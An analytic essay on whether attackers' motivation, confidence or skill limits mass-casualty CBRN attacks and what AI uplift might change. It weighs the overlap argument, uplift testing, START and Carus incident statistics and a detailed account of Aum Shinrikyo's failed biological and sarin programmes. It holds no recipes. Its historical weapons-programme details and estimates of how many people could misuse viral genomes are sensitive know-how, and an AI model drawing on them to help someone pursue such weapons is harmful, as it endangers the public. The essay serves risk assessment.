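# Attackers' motivation and confidence as limits on the catastrophic misuse of AI

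## What would it mean for motivation or confidence, and not skill, to be the main limit?

A mass-casualty weapon can kill hundreds of people or more in one use. Most such weapons are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN), but not every CBRN attack would cause mass casualties. In *WMD Terrorism*, Ackerman and Jacome (2018) point out that non-state groups usually have few resources and tend to plan chemical, biological or radiological attacks far below the scale of mass killing. As of 2018, Ackerman and Jacome could find no unequivocal case of a non-state group or individual carrying out a mass-casualty attack with a CBRN weapon.

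Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain difficult science and help users fix mistakes. Many researchers worry that they will give expert help to people who want to kill on a large scale. How much danger this adds depends on why such attacks are so rare now. If some number of people want to carry them out but fail for lack of skill, easy access to expertise removes the main obstacle. If hardly anyone wants to, it removes an obstacle that few people ever reached. It is also possible that some people would like the outcome but drop the idea because they expect to fail. Their decision depends on what they believe about their chances, and a chatbot could change that belief with or without changing the chances.

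### A burglar and a safe

A burglar learns that a shop keeps a safe in its back office. His *capability* is whatever he needs to open the safe: skill, tools, money, and time alone with it. His *confidence* is his estimate of his chance of success, which may be badly wrong. He may be competent but walk away because he overrates the lock, or get caught trying because he overrates his own skill. The *payoff* is what he expects to gain from success, judged by his own values, so private letters that are worthless to most thieves may be valuable to a blackmailer. His *motivation* is wanting that outcome enough to work for it, which depends on his patience and scruples as well as the payoff.

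A simple rule connects these. Write $p$ for his confidence, $V$ for the payoff and $C$ for the cost as he sees it, including effort, money, risk of prison and bad conscience. He tries the safe when

$$pV - C > A$$

where $A$ is the net value, to him, of the best other thing he could do, which is zero if he would otherwise stay at home.

Suppose a burglar thinks a safe holds $20,000, puts his chances of opening it at 10%, and counts the cost of trying as $3,000. The attempt is worth $2,000 to him before costs, so he stays at home. If he puts his chances at 30%, it is worth $6,000, or $3,000 after costs, so he goes. But if he expects an unlocked van down the road to bring him $4,000 after costs, he takes the van instead. Researchers on crime and terrorism call this substitution, which means switching to a method that is easier, surer or more useful. The burglar's own estimates determine whether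 he tries the safe, and its actual difficulty affects only what happens once he has started.

Public health researchers have applied the same reasoning from criminology to biological weapons. Mair and Mair (2003), in *A Complementary Approach to Bioterrorism Prevention*, list four things that a would-be attacker weighs: perceived effort, perceived risk, anticipated rewards, and the excuses that would justify the act. They stress analysing these from the attacker's own perspective. In the burglar's terms, effort, risk and the lack of an excuse all belong in $C$. Mair and Mair put the chance of success under rewards, and treat making the desired result less likely as one way to reduce the reward. That is reasonable for planning defences, but it merges how much an attacker wants a result with how likely they think it is. An attacker can come to think mass death more achievable without wanting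 it any more than before.

People don't have to do this arithmetic consciously for the rule to be useful. They only have to be more likely to try for something they want when they think the attempt will work. This tendency should be weakest in people for whom the attempt itself brings what they want, such as notoriety or a violent death, even if it fails.

AI could change every term. A chatbot might teach the burglar to open the safe, which would raise his real chances and, if he notices, $p$ as well. Fluent and encouraging answers might raise $p$ without improving his real chances, while frank answers about what could go wrong might lower it. $C$ falls if he no longer needs weeks of study, or an accomplice who could inform on him. $V$ rises if the chatbot points out a prize he had not thought of. $A$ rises if the chatbot makes online fraud easy, and he may then give up on safes permanently.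 A lower $p$ and a higher $A$ both make a break-in less likely.

Risk modellers already separate some of these quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has separate terms for the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the probability that an attempt succeeds. The paper also covers targets that become worth attacking only with AI's help, which have no attackers and no attempts beforehand. A model in which AI only multiplied the success rate would miss this change, because with zero attempts the expected number of successful attacks would stay at zero.

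### Three rival claims

The *binding constraint* is the factor that currently limits the number of attacks, so relaxing the other constraints changes little. If a town has fifty people who want to rob safes but no one who can open one, skill is the binding constraint. Teaching them safe-cracking would greatly increase thefts, but adding another would-be thief would have no effect. If the town is instead full of locksmiths who don't want to steal, motivation is the binding constraint, and teaching safe-cracking would do no harm.

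On the view that skill is the main limit for mass-casualty weapons, enough people already want to use them but lack the expertise to make and deliver one. The best support comes from groups that clearly wanted to use such weapons but could not. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also worked on several biological agents, and Ackerman and Jacome attribute its failure with them to crude delivery and harmless strains. If this view is right, an AI system that supplies the missing expertise raises the danger roughly in proportion to the number of willing people it enables to carry out an attack.

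Others think motivation is the limit. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), the biosecurity researcher David Manheim argues that anyone thinking about terrorism should start by asking why it is so rare, and answers that most people don't want to do it. In support, the article points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Organised groups have a further reason to hold back. *Going Viral*, an article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that a contagious disease would spread among a group's own supporters. That can make $V$ negative for a movement that wants to win a homeland or persuade a public.

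The comparison with PhDs is good evidence that people with PhDs in biology very rarely want to kill thousands of people. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because people who finish doctorates are not a random sample, and it cannot show what people without the training would do if they had the same ability.

The third claim is that the two limits interact. People seldom put in months of work and risk prison for something they expect to fail at, so a lack of skill can appear as a lack of interest. *Going Viral* defines threat in the standard way, as intent combined with capability, but warns that the two are not independent in practice or in theory. In Ackerman and Jacome's model, a group must become aware of a technology, decide to pursue it, and then succeed in acquiring it, and what other groups have done affects the decision. One successful attack, "even if by chance", could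 set off others by reducing the uncertainty about whether such an attack is possible. Their example from outside the field is how quickly several jihadist organisations took up drones as weapons. If this claim is right, AI could raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, and an assistant that doubled both would quadruple the number of successful attacks.

These claims are hard to tell apart from outside. People who gave up because the project looked hopeless leave no record, and neither do people who never wanted to try. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in the Transformer article that cyberattacks provide a huge sample of successes and failures, but biological attacks are so few that it is hard to say whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. The main limit may also differ by type of attacker. It could be skill for a cult,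 motivation for a working virologist, and confidence for a man acting alone.

### The overlap argument

Most public worry about AI and chemical or biological weapons rests on an argument about how few people have both the ability to make them and the desire to use them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the safety commitments that several AI companies have adopted, set it out in an appendix to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Karnofsky argues that a person with the right experience could make some of these weapons on a modest budget, though he concedes in a note that experts dispute this for biology. Such a person might also be able to coach a novice remotely. Only a small share of the population has the expertise, and the overlap with people who would want to use it "is even smaller". An AI model as good as the expert would give every user such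 a coach, removing the protection that the scarcity of experts provides.

Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people have the skill to assemble any influenza virus with a published genome, though he adds that others might put the number lower. There is no matching figure for people willing to carry out an attack. This is the argument's weak point, because the group who are both skilled and willing could be small simply because few people are willing. The argument needs a good number of willing people who lack the skill.

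Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality "and a lot to lose", while the disturbed loner who wants to kill has none of these. AI would "break the correlation" by raising the loner's ability to the expert's level.

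An example with invented numbers shows how much the correlation between skill and dishonesty matters. Suppose the burglar's town has 100,000 adults, of whom 100 can open safes and 1,000 would rob one if they could. If skill and dishonesty are unrelated, the expected number of people in both groups is one. If safe-openers are only a tenth as likely as other people to be dishonest, the expected number is 0.1. If everyone then learns to open safes, the number of people both able and willing becomes 1,000 in either case. That is a thousandfold rise in the first case and a ten-thousandfold rise in the second, because fewer of the original safe-openers were dishonest.

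The negative correlation is plausible, and the case of the PhDs fits it, but Amodei does not establish it. He acknowledges that many terrorists are fairly well educated, and answers that if successful attacks demand high ability, those who succeed will have it whatever the correlation in the wider population. This reasoning is sound for very difficult attacks. It explains less about terrorists who use guns and simple bombs, because those attacks require little ability and so success does little to select for it.

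Amodei considers the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen raised, to be that bad actors may not use AI's help. A biological attack could infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, is hard to aim at anyone in particular, and takes months of patience. He adds in a footnote that styles of murder come and go like fads. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became common later, though no change in technology caused the shift. But Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives change, ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers can be very patient, and only one attacker needs to have both the means and the wish to kill as many people as possible. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious across millions of people and a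 few years.

The exchange is about motivation. Amodei allows that motives can change and that new kinds of weapon could create new motives, but neither he nor Karnofsky, in making the argument, considers what would-be attackers believe about their own chances of success. Under the decision rule, the number of people who try depends partly on that belief. Of the 1,000 townspeople who would rob a safe if they could, those who do not believe the lessons worked will not try, so the overlap argument can overstate the danger. The argument can also understate the danger, since a person who never considered robbing a safe because it seemed impossible would not have counted as willing.

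### Why AI developers test capability

Karnofsky's commitments require certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain capability. For weapons, he suggests a threshold at which the model could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the ideal test, in which researchers would instruct "determined, reasonably talented people" to make and release a weapon, some with the AI model and some without, and compare how often they succeeded. The gap between the two groups is the model's *uplift*, or how much better people do with AI than with the tools they already had. Since no one can run that experiment, developers use harmless laboratory tasks and written questions instead.

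Developers have good reasons to work this way. They can measure and change what their models do, but there are too few cases to estimate well how many people want to commit mass murder. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Anthropic admits to "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of restrictions on access to information. Even work that sets out to describe attackers mostly describes their means. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts them by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon, but not by what they want. This focus on means is older than AI testing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised the US Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessments for relying on capabilities and worst cases while giving little weight to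 what was known about adversaries. It argued that the assessments therefore gave no indication of how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats.

Participants in an uplift trial are asked to try, so the trial measures the chance of success among people who are already trying. It doesn't measure whether AI changes how many people would start on their own. If the main effect of AI were to persuade hesitant people that a project was within their reach, the groups with and without the chatbot could do equally well, and the trial would show no uplift.

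## How often has anyone tried to use such weapons?

The fullest public list comes from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Its Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database covers people and groups acting independently of any state since 1990. The newest total, from Binder (2025) in *Foundational Datasets*, is 593 events up to mid-2024. These include plots that the police broke up, plans that the plotters dropped, and attempts to acquire material, as well as actual releases. Only 284 got as far as an attack or an attempted attack, which is about eight a year worldwide.

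A figure often cited in debates about AI comes from an earlier version of the database. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263, or 45%, succeeded. The rate was 26% for people acting alone (21 of 82) and 20% for biological agents (26 of 130). "Success" here includes attacks that hurt nobody. Righetti's numbers are close to Binder's counts of events that reached the attack stage, and Binder's own table uses "success" to mean reaching that stage.

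Most attacks killed nobody, as far as Binder could tell. Binder confirms deaths from the agent itself in 65 of the 284 attacks, with 546 people dead and at least 5,845 injured over 35 years. The true totals are probably higher, because public sources give no clear death toll for 28 of the attacks. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 980 deaths from the same database up to 2020. That figure is probably higher because it includes people killed by explosives, as when a group added chlorine to a truck bomb, while Binder counts only deaths from CBRN effects. Tin and colleagues also describe all 565 events in their version of the database as uses of CBRN weapons, which roughly doubles the number of attacks.

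### Which weapons, and whose

Chemicals featured in 77% of the events and 84% of the attacks. Biological agents featured in 22% of the events but only 10% of the attacks (28 attacks), so biological plots were much less likely than chemical ones to reach an attack. About half of the biological events involved toxins, usually ricin from castor beans. Toxins are poisons made by living things, and they cannot spread from person to person. Every biological attack on the list since 2011 has used one. Radiological attacks are rarer still, and the last was in 2009. The nuclear entries are attempts to acquire material.

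Many of the chemical attacks used nothing like a mass-casualty weapon. Anti-abortion activists carried out 22 of the 284 attacks. Butyric acid, a foul-smelling liquid that such activists have used against clinics, appears more often than the nerve agent sarin in Tin and colleagues' list of agents.

Formal organisations carried out 64% of the attacks, individuals 14% and small independent cells 8%, with the rest unknown. A few groups were responsible for most of the peaks in attacks: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place during an active insurgency. The 284 attacks therefore reflect far fewer than 284 separate decisions to take up such weapons. Attacks have become less common since about 2000. The last year with more than ten was 2017, and every attack since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia.

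Besides the Tokyo subway attack, Ackerman and Jacome name two events that come closest to a mass-casualty attack. The 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people and may have been sabotage. A 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia caused hundreds of casualties. In each case, either the intention or the number of victims is disputed.

### Biological cases over a century

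The standard source for the years before 1990 is *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, revised 2001), a working paper by W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University. Carus tried to trace every reported twentieth-century case in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. Of 269 alleged cases, Carus could confirm 180 involving terrorists, criminals or people whose motives were unclear.

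| Stage reached | Terrorist | Criminal | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |

Carus could confirm five terrorist groups that used or tried to use a biological agent within a hundred-year period. Only one, the Rajneeshees, demonstrably made anyone ill. This religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars in 1984 to make local people too sick to vote. About 751 people fell ill and none died.

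In *Bioterrorism*, Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) searched a different source, START's Global Terrorism Database, which lists terrorist attacks of every kind. They found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, which caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The Oregon poisonings would account for most of the injuries, and the 2001 anthrax letters for five of the deaths.

States have had far more money and expertise than these groups, and they too have seldom used biological weapons. Carus (2018), in *Biological Weapons*, counts around two dozen countries with suspected or known programmes over the previous hundred years. Most of the programmes were small and short-lived, and only two had sophisticated means of causing mass casualties or severe economic harm over a large area. Germany used biological agents covertly in the First World War. In the Second, Japan attacked China with them on a substantial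 scale, and resistance fighters and others made some clandestine use of them against Germany. Carus knows of very little use since 1945. Frischknecht, in *The History of Biological Warfare*, puts the twentieth century's deaths from biological weapons at several tens of thousands, mainly from the Japanese attacks. Governments that had working weapons but left them in storage must have had reasons other than lack of skill. Carus thinks the secrecy around these programmes points to a strong taboo, and fear of retaliation is another likely reason, though neither would necessarily restrain a lone actor who expects to die.

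### Bombs, guns and vehicles

*Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (2021) counts 168,003 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, with 339,435 deaths. Attackers used bombs or guns in three quarters of the attacks and CBRN weapons in 0.2%. Bombs and guns caused 67% of the deaths, or about 228,000. Terrorism of all kinds killed an average of nearly 6,800 people a year over this period, while CBRN effects killed an average of about 16 a year over the period Binder's data covers.

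The gap is smaller per attack. Binder's figures work out at about 1.9 deaths for each CBRN attack or attempt, against an average of 2.1 for all terrorist attacks. CBRN attacks have injured many more people, about 21 per attack against 3.2 for terrorism generally. This record gives someone who wants to kill many people little reason to choose these weapons over a bomb, but it includes no successful attack with a contagious disease, which is the case that worries people most.

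Vehicle attacks are a useful comparison because almost anyone can get a vehicle. Medical Xpress (2017) reports on a study of 2,817 terrorist attacks in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand from 2002 to 2016. Attackers used explosives in 49% of them, arson in 36%, firearms in 9.2%, and vehicles driven into crowds in 5.4%. There were therefore only about 150 vehicle attacks in fifteen years, in countries with hundreds of millions of drivers, so a lack of skill or access cannot explain the low number. This is good evidence that few people want to commit terrorist violence at all, but weaker evidence about how many of those few would choose a mass-casualty weapon if it were as easy to use as a car.

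### What the lists miss

START's researchers work only from public sources, so their findings depend on what governments and courts disclose. Of the 24 events recorded in China over 35 years, 22 are from 1998, when the government reported a series of events by one group. The United States has the most events of any country, and Binder suspects that open courts and press coverage explain much of its lead in the number of individuals START has identified.

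Abandoned plans are especially hard to detect. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters gave up, and at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then went back to a chemical plan before the police stopped it. Binder thinks a significant number of successful conventional attackers may have looked into CBRN weapons first, though nobody has shown this. If so, the lists badly understate how many people have been interested, and switching to conventional weapons has kept the number of CBRN attacks down. Righetti points out that successes are also easier to observe than attempts. The real success rate is therefore probably lower than 45%.

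The main START database deliberately leaves out purely criminal acts, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012. A newer START list of criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, has 71 events with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. About 20 of them involved ricin. Individuals were responsible for 87% of all 71 events, compared with 14% in the main database, so anyone who relies on the main database alone will underestimate how often people act by themselves.

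START also keeps a list of 541 individuals who used or pursued CBRN weapons, going back to 1932. Twelve of them, acting alone, each killed at least five people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. People with little training have evidently killed dozens of people with simple means, but that does not show that any of them could have killed hundreds or thousands.

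The same list bears on Amodei's suggestion that the wish to kill and the ability to do it seldom go together. Of the 148 people whose education START could establish, 54 had done some postgraduate study, a far higher share than in the general population. But START could not establish the education of the other 393, and a reporter is more likely to mention a doctorate than its absence. People with scientific training may also be more likely to think of such weapons, or to believe they could make them work.

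Hoaxes inflate the counts. Hoaxes and other threats make up 137 of Carus's 180 confirmed cases, and almost all the cases with no identifiable perpetrator are anthrax hoaxes. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, published estimates of biological crime and terrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year, depending on what the compilers include.

Trends are unreliable for the same reasons. Carus originally dated only three of twelve terrorist cases to the 1990s. After more research, he dated 19 of 27 to that decade, which looked like a surge of interest. Some of the surge may have been real, but researchers also find recent cases more easily than old ones.

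### Why the record fits more than one explanation

*Historical Precedence and Technical Requirements of Biological Weapons Use* (Frerichs, Salerno and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways of judging the threat of biological terrorism. Analysts who start from past use conclude that it is unlikely and would do little harm. Those who start from the skills and materials needed tend to see a serious and growing danger, because these are becoming easier to get. Neither approach measures how many people would try if they thought they could succeed.

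Very different numbers of attempts can produce the same rate of successful attacks. Suppose that in one world, 20 people a year try to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success. In another, one person tries every ten years, with a one in five chance. Both worlds should expect one successful attack every fifty years, and both have about an even chance of going 35 years without one. If AI then gave everyone who tried a one in five chance, the first world should expect four successful attacks a year, while the second should still expect one every fifty years.

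A complete list of attempts would make it easy to tell these two worlds apart, since it would contain 700 attempts over 35 years in the first and three or four in the second. The existing lists aren't enough, partly because they lack secret attempts and partly because analysts disagree about what the listed plotters intended. Carus identifies mass murder as an objective in only four of the 27 confirmed terrorist cases. Ackerman and Jacome, using an earlier version of START's data with 517 cases of all CBRN types, write that many were probably attempts to cause mass destruction.

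Righetti's estimate of the rate of attempts depends heavily on such judgements. Using cases compiled by the researcher Rose Hadshar, Righetti asks whether each known plotter would plausibly have pursued an epidemic disease if able to. Righetti settles on about two such people with science or engineering degrees in thirty years, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Even if the judgements about both people are right, two cases are so few that chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of about thirty.

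Frerichs and colleagues expected the risk to rise as technology lowered the barriers, but the number of recorded CBRN events has fallen since then, even as biological tools have improved. This is some evidence against the idea that lack of skill is the only thing holding attackers back. It doesn't show that fewer people want to attack, because better policing and the defeat of a few active groups could also have caused the decline. The data stop in mid-2024, so they provide almost no evidence about the effects of the much more capable AI systems released since.

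To tell whether people hold back from using such weapons because they lack motivation or because they lack confidence, researchers need to know why particular people gave up or failed. Even a perfect count of attempts would not show this. Binder argues that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

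## How much of the rarity is due to technical failure?

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program is the failure that researchers know best. No other private group is known to have invested as much in such weapons. As far as anyone can tell, Aum's biological attacks made nobody ill, while its chemical attacks killed 22 people.

The fullest account is *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also published in English as *Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his co-authors interviewed former members, some of them on death row, in Tokyo from 2008 onwards. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk, so much of what outsiders know about his work comes from colleagues, one of whom had competed with him for the leader's favour.

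### What the group had to work with

Aum began in 1984 as a yoga school under Shoko Asahara, a half-blind acupuncturist who later presented himself as a saviour. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Members who took vows gave the group everything they owned, which made it rich. It also attracted scientists, and the leaders of its weapons work included a physicist, a physician, a virologist and a chemist with a master's degree.

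In February 1990 Aum spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election and won no seats. Asahara received 1,783 votes. He had decided beforehand that losing would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction, and he soon ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison made by bacteria.

The group produced hundreds of tonnes of liquid and released it in and around Tokyo between 20 and 40 times that spring and summer. Its targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody outside the group noticed. One member fell into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Tests on mice also found no toxic effect, but some of the mice died anyway, so the group's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, had some doubt about the result.

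Aum dismantled its weapons facilities in late 1990 because it feared a raid after three of its leaders were arrested over a land purchase. Endo started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. In the summer of 1993, the group sprayed its product from the roof of its building in Kameido, Tokyo. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell in one day. Officials had inspected the outside of the building the day before and found no obvious danger to health.

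Several members accidentally inhaled the material and stayed well, so they began to suspect that it was harmless. Later genetic tests on surviving samples showed that it was a vaccine strain and that Endo had not made it deadly. Two former leaders told Danzig and colleagues that everyone involved had known it was a vaccine strain at the time, but had believed that Endo had made it deadly.

Bleek argues that Aum's biological programme faced more than enough obstacles to make it fail. The group probably never had a dangerous strain, and if it had obtained one, it would probably have struggled to grow it. Even if it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and their crude methods of release would have made few other people ill. Solving any one of these problems would have left the group facing the next, which makes it hard to identify a single binding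 constraint.

Even the number of failures is uncertain. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts by Aum with biological agents. Nakagawa pointed out to Danzig that the 1990 releases alone could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or as none at all, since the liquid wasn't really a weapon. Aum makes up so much of the record that the choice of count can determine the estimated success rate for biological attacks.

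### The sarin attacks

The chemical programme went further. Its chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, learned to make sarin mainly from published work, and had a small amount by the summer of 1993. Asahara's deputies then wanted 70 tonnes. Up to 100 members worked on a factory, which the United Nations estimated cost $30 million including its contents. The factory never produced any sarin, and all the sarin the group used came from small laboratory batches.

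Aum tried twice in late 1993 to kill the head of a rival religious movement, and failed both times. In the second attempt, the attackers' truck caught fire and one of them was poisoned and nearly died. In June 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto, targeting judges who were about to rule on a dispute involving the group. The judges survived, but the gas drifted into nearby homes, where it killed eight people and injured about 200. That December, members used VX, another nerve agent, to murder a man they suspected of being a police informer.

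On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin production near Aum's main compound. The group destroyed most of its stock. In March its leaders learned that a police raid was coming and decided to attack first. The chemists made a new batch within two days, about half as potent as the one used in Matsumoto, and on 20 March five members released it on Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died. The usual figure of about 6,000 injured consists mostly of people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. Some of those few hundred had problems with memory and movement for more than seven years.

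Danzig's team think the subway attack would have been considerably deadlier if Aum had kept its purer sarin or released the poor batch more effectively. Nakagawa believed that the factory would have worked within a few more years. He had no obvious reason to flatter the group by then, but his claim can't be checked, and the factory had already shut down by December 1994 after a series of leaks and accidents.

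### Why it carried on

Under the decision rule, years of failure should have lowered $p$, the group's estimate of its chances, until it gave up. Something like this happened slowly with biological weapons. After the anthrax failures of 1993, the leaders accepted that such weapons were harder to make than Endo had thought, and Asahara put more emphasis on chemical ones. Bleek reports that Asahara came to see American warnings about bioterrorism as a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end. The Japanese edition of Danzig's report says the opposite, that he thought the Americans were trying to deter terrorists. Bleek worked on the early stages of the research, and his version fits better with what someone might conclude after repeated failures, so the Japanese may be a mistranslation.

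This was substitution within a single group, since Aum lost confidence in one method but kept its aim. The change was incomplete, because Endo continued to promote his weapons to protect his standing, and the group tried botulinum toxin again as late as March 1995, five days before the subway attack.

The group's confidence fell slowly, partly because attackers can rarely tell why a biological attack failed. Endo said the sprayers had killed the bacteria, while others blamed the bacteria themselves. The group could check its sarin quickly and had a fair idea of what it had made, but it never found this out for its biological agents.

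Failure also did Aum very little harm. Nobody noticed the attacks of 1990. At the same time, Asahara held a seminar on a remote island and told followers to come and escape a coming disaster. About 1,000 people came, and many took vows there. Danzig's team found no sign that the risk of punishment ever affected the group's commitment to these weapons. Aum twice dismantled or destroyed what it had built when it expected a police raid, but it resumed the work each time.

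Members also treated Asahara's orders as the will of God, and the group tortured or killed some of those who resisted. When the interviewers asked Nakagawa why Asahara had returned to military projects in late 1992, he said that everything depended on the leader's mood. Most of the people doing the work either weren't weighing $pV - C$ or attached a very large $C$ to refusing. The rule describes Asahara's choice better than theirs, but only loosely. Danzig and colleagues saw no strategy behind his choice of weapons, and compared the leaders to children who drop a toy when it becomes difficult and pick up another.

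### How the group caused its own failures

Aum's leaders did most of the weapons work themselves. This helped keep it secret, but it meant the work went to a small circle of trusted believers rather than to people with the right expertise. Endo, for example, was a virologist, but the weapons he worked on came from bacteria. The group also preferred to make its own equipment, partly for secrecy and partly because Asahara thought it quicker and cheaper, but the equipment kept breaking.

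Rank made this worse. Endo had a high position because of his religious standing and fundraising, so his programme survived its failures. Tsuchiya was the better scientist but had little power. When he objected in 1994 that his superiors had chosen an inferior method, they reprimanded him and used it anyway. An engineer warned Hideo Murai, the head of science, that the truck for the second attack of 1993 would catch fire, and Murai told him to carry on.

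Asahara was impatient throughout. The group twice moved to mass production of a biological agent without establishing that the agent was harmful.

It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the task. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001) stresses that Aum failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff, and people often cite the case as evidence that biological weapons are beyond almost any private group. Bleek thinks the group's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty, and that later groups may be less inept. Danzig's team expect secrecy and hierarchy to cause similar trouble in other groups. An individual acting alone has no superior to overrule him, but he must also do the chemistry himself, without a specialist like Tsuchiya.

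### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced cook can feel when a dough needs more water, but a recipe can't fully convey this. According to the tacit-knowledge argument, making a biological weapon depends heavily on this kind of skill, so a novice couldn't do it just by reading the published science or having a machine explain it.

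Danzig and colleagues use the argument to explain why Aum did better with chemistry. They compare growing microbes to playing a sport or learning a foreign language, where reading helps but can't replace practice. Someone who has mastered one organism largely has to start again with another, and would find it hard to teach a colleague what they know. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the launch of the team's report that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. A Japanese anthrax researcher told the team that a skilled colleague had needed six months at a leading institute to learn a technique that Endo may have tried to pick up from papers.

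The contrast between the two programmes is less clear than this suggests. Danzig's team acknowledge that Tsuchiya was better at his subject than Endo was at his. Following recipes was also no longer enough for the chemists once Aum tried to build a factory. Nakagawa blamed the factory's failure on leaders who had never managed a large engineering project and who copied the laboratory process at a larger scale. Aum tried and failed to hire an experienced Russian engineer. So the chemical programme also ran short of practical experience, but only after it had enough poison to kill people.

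Aum is also problematic as evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because skill at growing a strain would not have helped if the group never had a dangerous one. A better-run programme might have caught the mistake early, and would be a much better test of whether practical skill is the main barrier.

The usual reply is that the cases are old. Aum did its work between 1990 and 1995, before many modern laboratory methods existed, and methods tend to become easier as companies build the difficult steps into kits, machines and services. In 2004, Frerichs and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, including Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of biological weapons, found that both states and private groups had struggled with at least one technical step. They called these difficulties "a real barrier" but expected it to keep getting lower. Danzig held a similar view in 2011. According to Fox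 News' *Study*, he thought that smaller chemical equipment and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, had raised the risk that small groups could make weapons capable of killing thousands.

The reply is right that failures from the 1990s are a poor guide to what is possible now. But progress has been uneven, so the whole task has not necessarily become easy. Simpler laboratory methods don't solve the management problems of a group that promotes people for their piety. Danzig's team also note that governments have tightened controls on dangerous strains since Aum's time, and they think police would now be more likely to notice a factory like Aum's. Because the cases are old, they are weaker evidence about the technical barrier today, which could be higher or lower than they suggest. A later section covers more direct evidence from trials in which novices do laboratory work with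 and without AI.

### How many people could do it?

If technical failure is what keeps attacks rare, few people should be able to carry one out. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, asked two specialists how many people in the United States could misuse the published genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought that adding the private sector could raise this by half or even triple it. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70 in total.

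Both started with a large group of biologists and multiplied by the share who would meet each requirement.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | about 100,000 academics and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000, including industry and technicians |
| Could get a virus from its genome | about a third | 10% |
| Have the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Could work for months without anyone noticing | no reduction | 1% |
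| Result | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 |

Sharkey also assumes that only about 75% of the academics have the basic laboratory skills. The published total seems to omit this adjustment, and including it would give 5,000 to 7,500.

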